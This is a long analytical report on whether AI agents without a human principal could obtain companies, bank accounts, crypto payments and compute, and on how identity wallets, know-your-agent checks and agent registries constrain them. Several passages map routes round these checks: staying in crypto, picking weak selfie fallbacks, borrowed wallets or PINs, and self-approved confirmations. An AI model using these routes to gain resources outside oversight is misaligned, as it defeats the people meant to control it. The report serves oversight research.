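Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws under which an AI system cannot be a legal person. These laws would make little difference to a company like Manfred's or to an AIC, because the company is the legal person in each case. A bill introduced in September 2025 in Ohio, where ClawBank registered Aineko LLC, would affect such arrangements more directly by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even a law of that kind would be hard to apply to a human manager who approved whatever an agent proposed.

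Rules about disclosing a company's owners probably matter more, and the United States and the United Kingdom have moved in opposite directions on them. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most US companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. An Ohio LLC had therefore been exempt for more than a year when BlockEden.xyz listed this reporting duty among Manfred's legal problems.

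Since November 2025, the UK has required new company directors and people with significant control over a company to verify their identities for the public register. Existing ones had a year to do the same. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. An agent trying to form a British company would therefore face an identity check at registration. In many US states, it could register a company first and face its first real check when opening a bank account.

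An American bank therefore has to do more of the checking for false or hired owners itself, because it has no complete federal register to compare applications with. A register would not stop a hired owner who reported truthfully, but it could show that one person was listed as the owner of 80 companies with accounts at 20 different banks.

### Why a wallet needs no identity and spending from it often does

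The holder of a cryptocurrency wallet's key spends from the wallet by signing a payment. A network of computers then checks that the signature matches the wallet's address and that the address has enough money. Any computer can generate a new key for free in a fraction of a second. Creating a wallet this way involves no firm, so a know-your-customer rule has none to apply to.

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet faces an identity check when it uses an exchange that has to identify its users, whether to buy coins with dollars or to sell coins to pay a bill in dollars. It would avoid these checks if its own customers paid in coins and its suppliers accepted them. How much the checks limit the agent therefore depends on how much it can earn and buy in cryptocurrency.

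Stablecoins make that economy more practical. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. An agent that held stablecoins could budget for its server bills without having to plan for its savings losing half their value in a month.

#### Payments without an account

The x402 standard, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published in 2025, lets software buy things without an account on the seller's website. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago but hardly anyone used.

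An agent requests something from a website, such as a dataset or an answer from an AI model. The site replies with code 402, a price, the coins it accepts and an address for payment. The agent signs a payment for that amount and repeats its request with the signature attached. The seller, or a payment firm working for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to the network, and the site then delivers what the agent requested. This usually takes seconds, and a purchase can cost less than a cent.

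The card-network protocols carry evidence that an identified customer gave permission. An x402 payment shows only that whoever holds the key approved it. A seller can still ask for proof that a person stands behind the agent, and payment firms can refuse addresses that appear on sanctions lists. But these checks are extra, and many sellers of cheap digital goods have no reason to pay for them.

By early 2026, x402 had carried more than $600 million in payments and nearly 500,000 AI wallets were active, according to figures that the Miami Herald took from DailyCoin, a cryptocurrency news site. That averages about $1,200 per wallet over that whole period, less than the $1,460 it would cost to rent one processor for a month at the price assumed earlier. The average is a rough guide at best, because one owner can run thousands of wallets, money that moves back and forth counts every time, and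 a few wallets may account for most of the volume. The figures also don't show how many wallets belonged to agents whose owners had lost interest or control, though probably very few did.

#### What stablecoin rules cover

The United States enacted the GENIUS Act in July 2025, and it takes full effect by January 2027 at the latest. The act brings stablecoin issuers under anti-money-laundering law and requires them to identify their account holders. These are the customers who buy coins from the issuer or redeem them, and most are exchanges and other large firms. Someone who receives coins from another user has no account with the issuer, so this duty does not cover an AI agent that its own customers pay directly.

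European rules concentrate on exchanges. Since the end of 2024, an exchange in the EU has had to collect information about both sides of a transfer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet that they say is theirs, the exchange must verify that they control it. This ties some private wallets to real people, but only wallets used with an exchange.

The largest issuers can also freeze their coins at any address without knowing who holds the key, and this power may matter more than identification. Under the GENIUS Act, issuers must be technically able to freeze coins when the law requires it. An agent whose coins were frozen would be worse off than a person, since it could not go to court to recover them. But someone would first have to discover the agent and persuade the issuer or a court to act. Freezing also works only for coins that have an issuer, so bitcoin, for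 example, cannot be frozen this way.

### Proposals to make compute providers check customers

If the law required companies that rent out processors to identify their customers, the requirement would cover AI agents that pay for processors, wherever their money came from. None of the rules on banks, companies or stablecoins does this.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. Providers would have had to ask all customers for some information to find out which ones were foreign. No final rule appears to have followed. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress considered in 2026, would let the government apply export controls to the use of advanced processors over the internet. This would give providers a strong reason to know who their foreign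 customers are, but the bill would not create a general identification requirement.

Both measures were designed to keep foreign governments and criminals away from American computing power, so they would miss an agent that used an American company with an American owner. They also mostly wouldn't apply to providers in other countries. For now, providers largely decide for themselves what a customer has to prove.

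A rule that applied to everyone using more than a certain number of processors would address the danger better. It would work best against very large models, because the 160 processors in the earlier example have to sit close together on a fast network, so their operator could not easily split them among many small accounts. It would be less effective against many copies of a small model, since each copy could stay below the threshold.

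### Where a verified person still has to appear

Companies and cryptocurrency wallets remove the human at different points. The table shows what an agent would need from each under the rules of late 2026.

| Step | Whether someone checks a person's identity |
|---|---|
| Registering a company | In the UK, yes. In many US states, no |
| Getting a US tax number | The form needs a real individual's number, but nobody compares a face |
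| Opening a company bank account | Yes, for signers, large owners and one person in control |
| Joining Delaware's sandbox, if it becomes law | A named individual as contact, with any verification left to later rules |
| Holding and sending coins | No |
| Exchanging coins for ordinary money | Yes, in most large economies |
| Buying small services with coins | Only if the seller chooses to ask |
| Renting thousands of processors | Usually, because the provider wants to know who will pay |

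Without a human, an agent trying to use a company as its legal identity can obtain only a certificate of registration. A human has to pass an identity check before the agent can receive any money through the company. The check is strict, but it happens mostly at the start, and the same person can pass it for one company after another.

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can in principle earn, save and buy small amounts of computing power without any person passing an identity check. If its needs are modest, legal identity checks then no longer limit it, but it still has to find customers who pay in cryptocurrency and keep its machines running. At larger scale, it faces identity checks again, but only because cloud providers choose to make them.

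## Digital identity wallets and signed credentials

A digital identity wallet is a phone application that holds identity credentials signed by an issuer, usually a government, and tied to the holder's device. It is unrelated to a cryptocurrency wallet. A bank that accepts one no longer has to judge whether a photographed document or a face on a screen is genuine, which many products failed to do in the DHS trials. EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. If banks came to rely on these wallets, an agent with a forged identity would face a much harder check than it does today. The effect would depend largely on how banks treat customers who have no wallet.

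### From issuance to the signature check

The issuer must first establish who the applicant is. The EU's digital identity regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, requires "assurance level high", the strictest of its three levels. An applicant might visit an office, or log in with an existing electronic identity and hold an identity card against their phone so the phone can read the card's chip.

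The phone then creates a public cryptographic key, which anyone may see, and a linked private key, which stays inside tamper-resistant hardware. The hardware can sign messages with the private key but never reveals it. The EU's rules on certifying wallets, also on EUR-Lex, give secure chips built into phones, embedded SIMs and external smartcards as examples of such hardware. Many phones lack a suitable chip that the wallet can use, so some wallets keep the key in secure hardware at the provider, and the phone unlocks it remotely.

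The issuer signs a statement that joins the holder's details to the public key:

credential = Sign_issuer(name, date of birth, …, holder's public key)

When the holder later applies for a bank account, the bank sends the wallet a random number that it has never used before. The wallet shows who is asking and for which details. The holder approves with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan on the phone, and the secure hardware signs a reply:

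reply = Sign_holder(random number, bank's name)

The bank checks the credential against the issuer's published key, and the reply against the public key inside the credential. It also checks that the issuer has not revoked the credential. The random number prevents a thief from reusing a recorded reply elsewhere.

The holder does not have to reveal everything in the credential. In one common design, the issuer signs a scrambled version of each detail separately, and the wallet unscrambles only the ones the holder agrees to share. A customer could prove to a wine shop that they are over 18 without giving their name, while a bank would ask for their full legal identity.

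A deepfake, however realistic, doesn't help an impostor when a bank checks a signed credential, because the bank never looks at a face. The impostor would need either the holder's private key or a forged signature from the issuer. Nobody can forge that signature as long as the cryptography is sound and the issuer protects its own key.

### Where impostors would go instead

An attacker who cannot fool the bank can try to fool the issuer during enrolment. In April 2026, the European Commission published rules on enrolling wallet users remotely. According to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Implementing Act for remote EUDI Wallet onboarding*, a person can start with an electronic identity at the middle assurance level, "substantial", and reach level "high" through additional remote steps, which may include biometrics. Enrolment can therefore still include a face comparison.

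Moving the identity check from banks to the wallet's issuer is probably an improvement, because a government can compare the applicant with its own records and afford a stricter check than most banks. Suppose an impostor applies for accounts at ten banks, each of which wrongly accepts 1% of impostors. On average, the impostor opens 0.1 accounts. If an issuer wrongly accepts only 0.1% of impostors and its wallet opens all ten accounts, the average falls to 0.01. But if the issuer is no stricter than the banks, the average stays at 0.1, and the 1% of impostors who succeed get all ten accounts.

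Italy's digital identity wallet accepts enrolment through SPID, a login system with over 41 million registered users in which private companies issue the identities. A person may hold SPID identities from several companies, and criminals have already obtained additional ones in other people's names and used them to divert tax refunds and pensions.

Providers also have to restore wallets for people who lose their phones. If a provider asks only for an email and answers to a few personal questions, an impostor can get around the strong identity check done at issuance by posing as a customer with a new phone. A careful provider repeats the identity check, which costs money and annoys honest customers. Someone who controls the holder's existing phone, or tricks the holder into approving a request, doesn't need to go through recovery.

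The signature check offers no protection against a holder who lends or sells access, because the person is real, the credential is valid, and the phone and PIN can change hands together. Wallets might make this trade more attractive, since one purchase buys an identity that works at every service that accepts it. The regulation gives holders a log of every transaction, which would help a victim of theft but not a bank dealing with someone who bought access from a willing holder. It also forbids issuers and others to track where credentials are used unless the holder permits it, so no wallet provider would notice that one person had identified themselves to 20 banks in a week. An authority that already suspected the person could find out, because each bank would know the customer's name and EU countries keep central registers of bank accounts.

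Digital identity wallets prevent an AI agent without a principal from passing an identity check with software alone. To pass, the agent would need access to a particular person's device, a mistake by the issuer, or a human accomplice.

### The EU timetable

On 5 December 2026, 19 days before the deadline, no member state appeared to have a wallet that had completed the EU's approval process. Denmark, France and Italy had live services awaiting approval, and Denmark's did not yet offer all the functions the regulation requires.

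Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three countries had delivered digital identity wallets and 24 would miss the deadline. In December Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official responsible for digital transformation, said that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Both can be right if Euronews counted apps that people can download and Ozols counted certified wallets that services in other countries must recognise. A few certified wallets could still arrive in time. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) expected in July that three front-runners would publish them by the end of the year, according to its *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*.

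Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*), which would be nine days late. Latvia expects to launch in the first half of 2027. Estonia, where people have used digital identities for two decades, only opened its tender in May 2026, and its Information System Authority (RIA) thought it could take about a year to sign a contract.

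Part of the delay comes from the European Commission. Ozols said it was still developing certification requirements, and it spent part of 2026 amending technical rules it had adopted only one or two years earlier. Even so, a 2026 progress report published by the Council of the EU rated the wallet as the only one of 42 digital recommendations to have made significant progress.

Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* cites a survey by IDnow, a company that sells identity checks, in which 51% of consumers in France and Germany had never heard of the wallet. It also reports that Germany's test programme found that registering the services that want to accept wallets was a bottleneck. A bank cannot ask for a credential until it has registered, and RIA did not expect even a basic version of Estonia's register to be ready until around the turn of the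 year.

### What banks must accept, and when

Public services that require electronic identification must accept the wallets from the end of 2026, and some private services must do so from the end of 2027. According to RIA, the duty may apply in banking, telecommunications, healthcare, energy, transport and education, but its exact scope depends on further EU and national rules.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies earlier, from 10 July 2027. It lets banks verify a person's identity by examining an identity document, with supporting information where relevant, or by accepting an electronic identity with an assurance level of substantial or high. Draft technical standards that the European Banking Authority put out for consultation in 2025 would require banks to use an electronic identity or a similarly regulated trust service for remote customers. Banks could examine a document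 remotely only if the customer could not reasonably be expected to provide either. If the final standards keep this order of preference, they will do more to displace the selfie check than the wallet law will.

A wallet alone will not complete a bank's checks on a customer. Roberto Garavaglia, a payments adviser quoted by Biometric Update, argued that the enrolment rules do not automatically make wallets "AML-ready", because regulators still have to settle how the identity rules and the money-laundering rules fit together. Banks must also record where a customer usually lives, but the EU's identity credential does not have to include an address.

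No general EU rule requires cloud providers to identify the people who rent their processors. The wallet regulation could restrict providers that want to do so, because a service that relies on wallets may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires identification. A pseudonymous customer would still need a real wallet, so the rule would not let an agent open an account by itself. But the provider might not learn that the same person also had accounts at several of its competitors.

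### The United States and the United Kingdom

The American counterpart is the mobile driving licence, which is signed by a state's licensing agency and stored on a phone. An international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, has covered presenting one in person since 2021, and a later specification covers presenting one online. By the end of 2025 about 20 states issued them, and airport security was their best-known use. No federal law requires banks to accept them. In January 2025 President Biden signed an executive order that encouraged federal agencies to accept digital identity documents, but President Trump removed those provisions in June.

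NIST published the fourth edition of its digital identity guidelines in the summer of 2025. The guidelines bind federal agencies, and many companies follow them voluntarily. They set three levels of identity assurance. The highest requires applicants to appear in person, either before a trained employee or at a supervised kiosk. The middle level, which many online services aim for, allows applicants to prove their identity entirely remotely. In the new edition, NIST added controls against synthetic media and attackers who replace the camera feed, and for the first time described how services should accept credentials from a wallet that the user controls.

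At NIST's middle level, an identity provider can verify an applicant through a biometric comparison, digital evidence such as a signed credential, or a non-biometric method such as a code sent to a validated address. Any one of these is enough, so an impostor would look for the one they could pass most easily.

The UK has no equivalent of the EU mandate. Private companies can have their identity services certified against a government trust framework, which Parliament gave a statutory basis in 2025. The government was still building a wallet in the spring of 2026. Banks may use certified services or continue with their own checks. UK Finance, the banking industry's association, has asked for clearer rules on digital verification, partly because AI agents raise new questions about authorisation and liability, according to Liang's *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital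 verification* (2026).

### The fallback channel

A fallback channel is the procedure a service offers to customers who cannot use its strongest identity check. For most banks that accept wallets, the fallback will be the check they use now, a photographed document and a selfie.

EU law protects this alternative. The regulation makes wallets voluntary, forbids services from disadvantaging people who do not use one, and requires that other existing means of identification remain available.

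Suppose that 80% of a bank's new customers use a wallet and 20% use the selfie check. An impostor has a 0.1% chance of passing through the wallet and a 2% chance of passing through the selfie check. (Both figures are illustrative.) If impostors chose their channel in the same proportions as honest customers, their average chance would be:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

That would be a fourfold improvement on the 2% they had before wallets existed. But impostors can choose, and one who knows the odds will always take the selfie check. Their chance of success is then the larger of the two:

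max(0.1%, 2%) = 2%

The wallet has therefore not made it any harder for an agent to open an account at the bank, even if four in five customers now prove their identity with unforgeable credentials.

Wide use of wallets still helps indirectly, because it leaves fewer applications in the fallback and staff can review a larger share of them. Suppose the bank receives a million applications a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its staff can review 50,000 by hand. Suppose also that a reviewer catches half of the fakes that the software missed. Without wallets, staff can review 5% of applications, and an impostor's chance of getting through is 1.95%. If 80% of honest applicants use the wallet, about 200,800 applications go through the fallback. Staff can review a quarter of them, but the impostor's chance falls only to 1.75%. At 97% wallet use, the fallback receives about 31,000 applications,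 so staff can review them all and the chance falls to 1%.

The benefit therefore comes late, when only a small minority still uses the fallback. Banks could get it sooner by improving the fallback, for example by reading passport chips or requiring branch visits. Courts may eventually have to decide whether requiring a branch visit unlawfully disadvantages people without wallets.

Customers with wallets could help to close the fallback for themselves if they could tell banks to accept no other proof of identity in their name, much as Americans can freeze their credit files. A stolen copy of their identity card would then be much less useful. This would not protect people who never get a wallet, and an impostor would presumably impersonate one of them instead.

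The same reasoning applies between banks and between countries. An agent that can be paid anywhere doesn't need to apply to a German bank that requires d-you if a bank elsewhere accepts a selfie as proof of identity. A perfect EU system would protect EU accounts, but it would limit what an agent can acquire overall only if the agent needed an EU account.

### Whether a holder can let an agent present a credential

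The EU regulation requires credentials to be presented "under the sole control of the user", who can be a natural or legal person, or a natural person who represents another. A human employee can therefore use a company's wallet, but the definition does not include software acting on its own. The technical framework for the wallets also requires the user to approve each release of data.

An agent can still do nearly all the work around that approval. It can choose the bank, fill in the application and trigger the request, and the holder then taps the phone. This is compatible with the rules and much quicker than the procedure at Meow, where the owner's part takes about five minutes. So although a wallet makes a false identity much harder to create, it makes a real one easier to lend. If approving a request takes 20 seconds, a willing holder could approve 100 in about 33 minutes, instead of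 more than eight hours at Meow's pace.

An owner might even give the agent the PIN and control of the phone. That would break the sole-control rule, but the bank would receive a valid reply and could not tell who typed the PIN. A wallet that required a fingerprint or face scan would be harder to hand over, since an agent has neither a fingerprint nor a face. But wallets generally also accept a PIN as a fallback, partly because some people cannot use biometrics.

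Formal delegation, like AP2's payment mandates, would be safer. The holder would use the wallet once to sign a limited permission, and the agent would show that instead of the holder's identity. The bank could then see that it was dealing with an agent, and the holder could withdraw the permission without losing the wallet. Credentials issued directly to agents would serve the same purpose.

If regulators instead allowed agents to present a person's full identity under a standing permission, the check would show only that the person had agreed at some earlier date. An agent whose owner had lost interest could keep opening accounts until the permission expired. Requiring fresh approval each time therefore matters more to evaluators than the strength of the signature, at least for agents that start out with a principal.

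### Objections to compulsory wallets

A government could remove the fallback by making wallets compulsory. The strongest objections concern privacy and exclusion.

Digital rights groups warned in September that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Tracking is possible partly because an ordinary digital signature is a unique number. Two services that receive the same signed credential can compare the numbers and learn that they have the same customer, even if neither knows the customer's name. Issuing a batch of credentials and using each one once prevents this matching, but an issuer that cooperated with a service could still recognise its own signatures. Cryptographers who reviewed the EU design in 2024 recommended a different kind of signature that lets a holder prove they have a valid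 credential without showing the same number twice. Phone hardware mostly does not support such signatures yet.

Privacy groups also fear that once identification takes one tap, many more services will demand it. The regulation tries to prevent this by making services declare in advance which data they will request, and by protecting pseudonyms. These protections limit how often people must identify themselves, while evaluators worried about agents would prefer more frequent identification. Privacy and oversight conflict here because anything that lets a bank or an authority see that one identity is in use in 50 places also lets it track an honest person across them.

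Compulsory wallets would also exclude people who have no smartphone, or one too old to receive security updates. Others have a disability that makes the app hard to use, share a phone with relatives, or lack the papers needed to enrol. Refugees and recent migrants often need a bank account before their documents are in order. A bank that served only wallet holders would turn all these people away to stop impostors, who in most years make up a tiny fraction of its applicants.

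Recent votes and petitions suggest that making digital identity compulsory would be politically difficult. Swiss voters approved a state electronic identity in September 2025 with only 50.4% of the vote, although the law makes it voluntary. In the same month, the British government announced a compulsory digital identity for people starting a job. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and the government dropped the compulsion in January 2026. EU legislators would have to amend their own regulation to make digital identity compulsory. A bank's fallback is more likely to shrink gradually as branch visits and chip readings replace selfies.

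## Registering agents and tracing them to a responsible party

A digital identity wallet shows a bank which person holds an account, but not whether that person or an AI agent is using it. Governments and payment companies are developing checks to fill this gap. Know your agent (KYA) checks establish which agent is acting, who operates it and what its principal allowed. Agent registration lists an agent and its responsible operator in a record that services or authorities can consult. Neither would make an agent a legal person, but both would help a bank or cloud provider find someone to hold responsible, and might let it refuse agents that have no responsible party.

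### Identifiers, signatures, checks and duties

People use "agent ID" for several different things. The simplest is an identifier, a number or name that refers to one agent in a record, as a number plate refers to one car. Anyone can copy an identifier, so by itself it doesn't prove who is using it.

A signature on the agent's web traffic is harder to copy. The company that operates the agent publishes a public key at a known web address, and the agent uses the matching private key to sign each request it sends to a website. The signature covers the site's address and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it at another site or after it expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same technique. The signature shows which operator's key the agent holds, but not which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed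 it to do.

In *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026), Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies said a know-your-agent (KYA) check comes down to asking who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. To answer these questions, a payment company might verify the operator's company papers, test the agent before admitting it and check the customer's permission at each purchase.

A legal duty to register agents applies to people and companies. The duty proves nothing about a particular agent, but authorities can punish an operator who ignores it.

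| | What it proves | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That a record exists under this number or name | Whoever keeps the record |
| Signature on web traffic | That the sender holds the operator's key | The operator, by withdrawing the key |
| KYA check | That a known party stood behind the agent when the check took place | The firm that made the check, or the principal for their own permission |
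| Legal duty to register | Nothing about any one agent | The legislature, though an authority may strike out an entry |

An operator can stop its agent at every site that checks signatures by withdrawing its key, but a bank that withdraws its approval stops the agent only at that bank, unless other firms act on the same information.

### Research proposals and unsolved problems

A register of people can give each person one entry for life, but software is harder to count. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, distinguishes the trained model, the agent that someone configures from it, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority that a principal has delegated. A thousand copies of one agent can run at the same time. A register of configurations would list them once, while a register of running processes would need a thousand entries,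 many of them out of date within minutes.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. They considered IDs most justified for systems that can do a lot in the world, for example by making payments.

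*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, focuses on what an agent has authority to do. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with" buttons, so that an agent would carry three linked tokens that identify the user, identify the agent and record what the user has delegated to it. A service could then tell the agent from its user, which it cannot do when the user gives the agent a password. Chan's proposal would be more useful to an investigator, and South's to a service deciding whether to allow a request. Both depend on honest issuers and on services that ask for the credentials.

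Otsuka and colleagues found that no existing standard covers an agent's whole life. They rated the best method of authenticating running software as ready for production, but found that OAuth handles delegation well only when it involves a single step. They named five gaps:

- checking that an action matches what the principal meant
- keeping someone accountable when agents delegate to other agents
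- confirming that an agent is still the one that somebody enrolled
- opaque and poorly enforced governance
- keeping identity systems workable in daily operation.

The most serious gap in tracing agents to people appears when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose a user authorises a shopping agent, which passes part of the task to a research agent, which asks another agent to rent a server. Each agent should receive less authority than the one before it. But no standard in use lets the server's provider check the whole chain back to the user.

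An agent can also change after registration. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an attacker who registers an agent, builds up a good reputation for it and then secretly swaps in another model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with a recorded profile, which would expose the swap even if the registrar had been deceived. But Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can respond differently to identical inputs and that changing its configuration alters its behaviour. A comparison strict enough to catch most swaps would probably also flag legitimate agents after a routine update.

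Many organisations cannot yet identify their own agents. According to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Even if an outsider traced an agent to such a company, the company might not know which agent had acted.

### What the law requires in late 2026

No binding rule in the European Union, the US states, China or Singapore appears to require operators to register individual AI agents.

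Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest. Its transparency duties, which took effect in August 2026, require providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. This helps someone chatting with a machine, but it seems to apply little to an agent filling in a web form that no human reads. Otsuka and colleagues add that the Act does not say who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate.

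The United States has no federal law on AI identity. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). California has banned some deceptive uses of bots in sales and elections since 2019, but it doesn't keep a register of bots. Delaware's proposal for agent-run companies is still a draft.

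China already has filing duties that it could extend to agents. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that providers of generative AI must file their algorithms with the national internet regulator and their services with its provincial offices. A filing identifies the company behind a product, not each agent that a customer runs with it. In May 2026 three Chinese authorities issued what Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as implementation guidelines on agents. As Geopolitechs reported, the document covers registration platforms and digital identities for agents, but only as matters to research and explore.

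The same document may lead to stricter duties in some sectors. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that healthcare, public safety and other high-risk sectors will face mandatory standards and filing requirements, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. A shopping agent or a freelance programming agent would presumably count as low-risk. Zhao, a partner at Rimon Law, sees China moving from broad principles to detailed, operational rules, which makes a wider filing duty plausible.

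Singapore relies on guidance. Its Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. Its cybersecurity agency has separately recommended controls against agents that pose as someone else.

#### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to a registration law. On 12 November 2026, its cabinet approved a bill to let people register an "agent code" (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). The code would show whether a person or an agent acting in their name had carried out a transaction, and would tie the transaction to that person (Äripäev, *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise*, 2026). The bill would create a public register but apparently would not require anyone to use it.

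Estonian services have no uniform way to tell a person from their agent. Tähismaa (2026) reported in *Ministeerium* in September that the government was preparing trials with RIA and service providers.

The plan builds on a delegation system that Estonians already use. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) gives the example of an accountant who files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. The tax office therefore knows that she is not the owner, what she may do and when her authority ends. In the design Ilves describes, each person could request a second code in the same format as their personal one, probably beginning with 9. The code would belong to the person, not to a particular program, so the owner could change software without registering again. The Estonian government's *Prime Minister Michal* announcement in June said that an owner could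 restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing documents or paying up to a limit.

A code of this kind would make it easy to find the person responsible but harder to find a faulty product. If copies of one agent misbehaved for 500 owners, the register would list 500 people, and investigators would need another way to discover that they all used the same software.

Estonia's government first planned to let both companies and individuals register agents, with several allowed per person. Under the narrower plan described in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), only individuals will be able to register agents at first, and only one each. This makes the scheme less useful to businesses, but it also prevents anyone from lending their name to more than one agent.

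### Voluntary standards and pilots

NIST has published a concept paper on agent identity with five focus areas. Otsuka and colleagues considered its direction sound but noted it gives no guidance on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said in August that there was still no unified way to establish an agent's identity across government agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

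Payment companies have more power to enforce a voluntary standard because they can exclude agents that do not meet it. On 10 September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced joint work on a KYA framework under which they would trace each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, assess it against shared security and behavioural requirements, and monitor its transactions continuously. According to Reuters, they want card networks, wallets and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents across different payment systems.

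The collaboration is at an early stage. The companies said they would "explore opportunities" to work towards common principles, but each network will still do its own verification and make its own decisions. An agent admitted by Visa would therefore not automatically be able to pay through Mastercard, and one expelled by Visa might keep its access elsewhere. The work builds on a framework from Singapore's financial regulator and covers payment systems in Singapore, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*.

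Hong Kong's regulators are preparing the broadest set of trials. They chose 36 projects from nearly 100 proposals for a supervised test environment, with technical trials to start later in 2026, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*. The most relevant is a project by the telecommunications company HKT (2026) to develop an "Agentic ID" that ties each agent to a verified person or company. The project uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a fact is true that don't reveal the data behind it. Octopus (2026), which runs Hong Kong's transit payment card, will test agentic commerce. Visa (2026) and Bank of China (Hong Kong) plan to connect the bank's agent to a restaurant platform and a mobile operator.

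Two pilots elsewhere have involved business payments. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which Visa and two invoicing companies, BILL and Billtrust, let authenticated agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. In the other, an agent of the South Korean card issuer Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and authority, and compared each trade request with a signed mandate. Its own agent then carried out the trade, refused it or passed it to a human.

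These pilots can show whether registered agents work smoothly. None of the announcements describes a test with an agent that tries to avoid registration, the most important case when an agent acquires resources by itself.

### Agents that do not declare themselves

Registration binds only the agents that declare themselves. An undeclared agent can open a browser, log in with a customer's password and click through the same pages as the customer. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that a service may receive the same account details, device signals and traffic from the agent as from its owner. He advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

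Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A lawsuit can restrain a company because the company has offices and a bank account, but it can't restrain an agent that nobody operates.

The objection is very strong for agents working in their owners' browsers, but somewhat weaker for agents without a principal. These have no owner's laptop or phone to work from, so they probably run on rented servers, and their traffic looks different. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments company, told Daly that a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server might look suspicious even when a customer's agent is making it legitimately.

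#### Refusing undeclared automation

A service can respond by refusing unsigned automated traffic. How much honest business it loses depends on how many honest agents sign. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 purchase attempts from cloud servers, 900 from honest agents and 100 from dishonest ones. If none of the agents signed, refusing all the attempts would lose the shop nine honest customers for every dishonest agent it stopped. If 90% of the honest agents signed and no dishonest ones did, the unsigned attempts would include 90 from honest agents and 100 from dishonest ones, so more than half would be dishonest. Refusing them would lose the shop a tenth as many good sales as when no agents signed. If only 50% of the honest agents signed, about 18% of the unsigned attempts would be dishonest.

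So registration can help to catch agents that never register, provided that most of the others do. (The figures are illustrative, and a dishonest agent that obtained a valid signature would escape.)

Refusing undeclared agents blocks more people by mistake when the agents work through ordinary browsers. If a million people and 10,000 undeclared agents visit a site, a detector that catches 80% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people will stop 8,000 agents and 10,000 people. People who use screen readers or privacy tools are among the most likely to be flagged. Requiring signatures also favours agents from large companies over programs that hobbyists run at home, because no recognised operator will vouch for the hobbyists' programs.

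#### Limiting the action

Loosemore mainly proposes limiting the action itself, whoever performs it. Without having to detect an agent, a service can cap spending, ask the customer for fresh confirmation before anything important, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result.

The effect of confirmation requests and caps on an agent that is acquiring resources depends on whether the agent has an owner. If an agent misuses its owner's account, a confirmation request sent to the owner's phone can expose the misuse. If the agent opened the account itself with a false identity, the request goes to an email address or phone number that the agent controls, and the agent can approve it. To stop that agent, the service would have to require something that needs a person, such as a new face comparison or a reply from a digital identity wallet. Caps work in both cases, but an agent can get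 around a per-account cap by opening more accounts.

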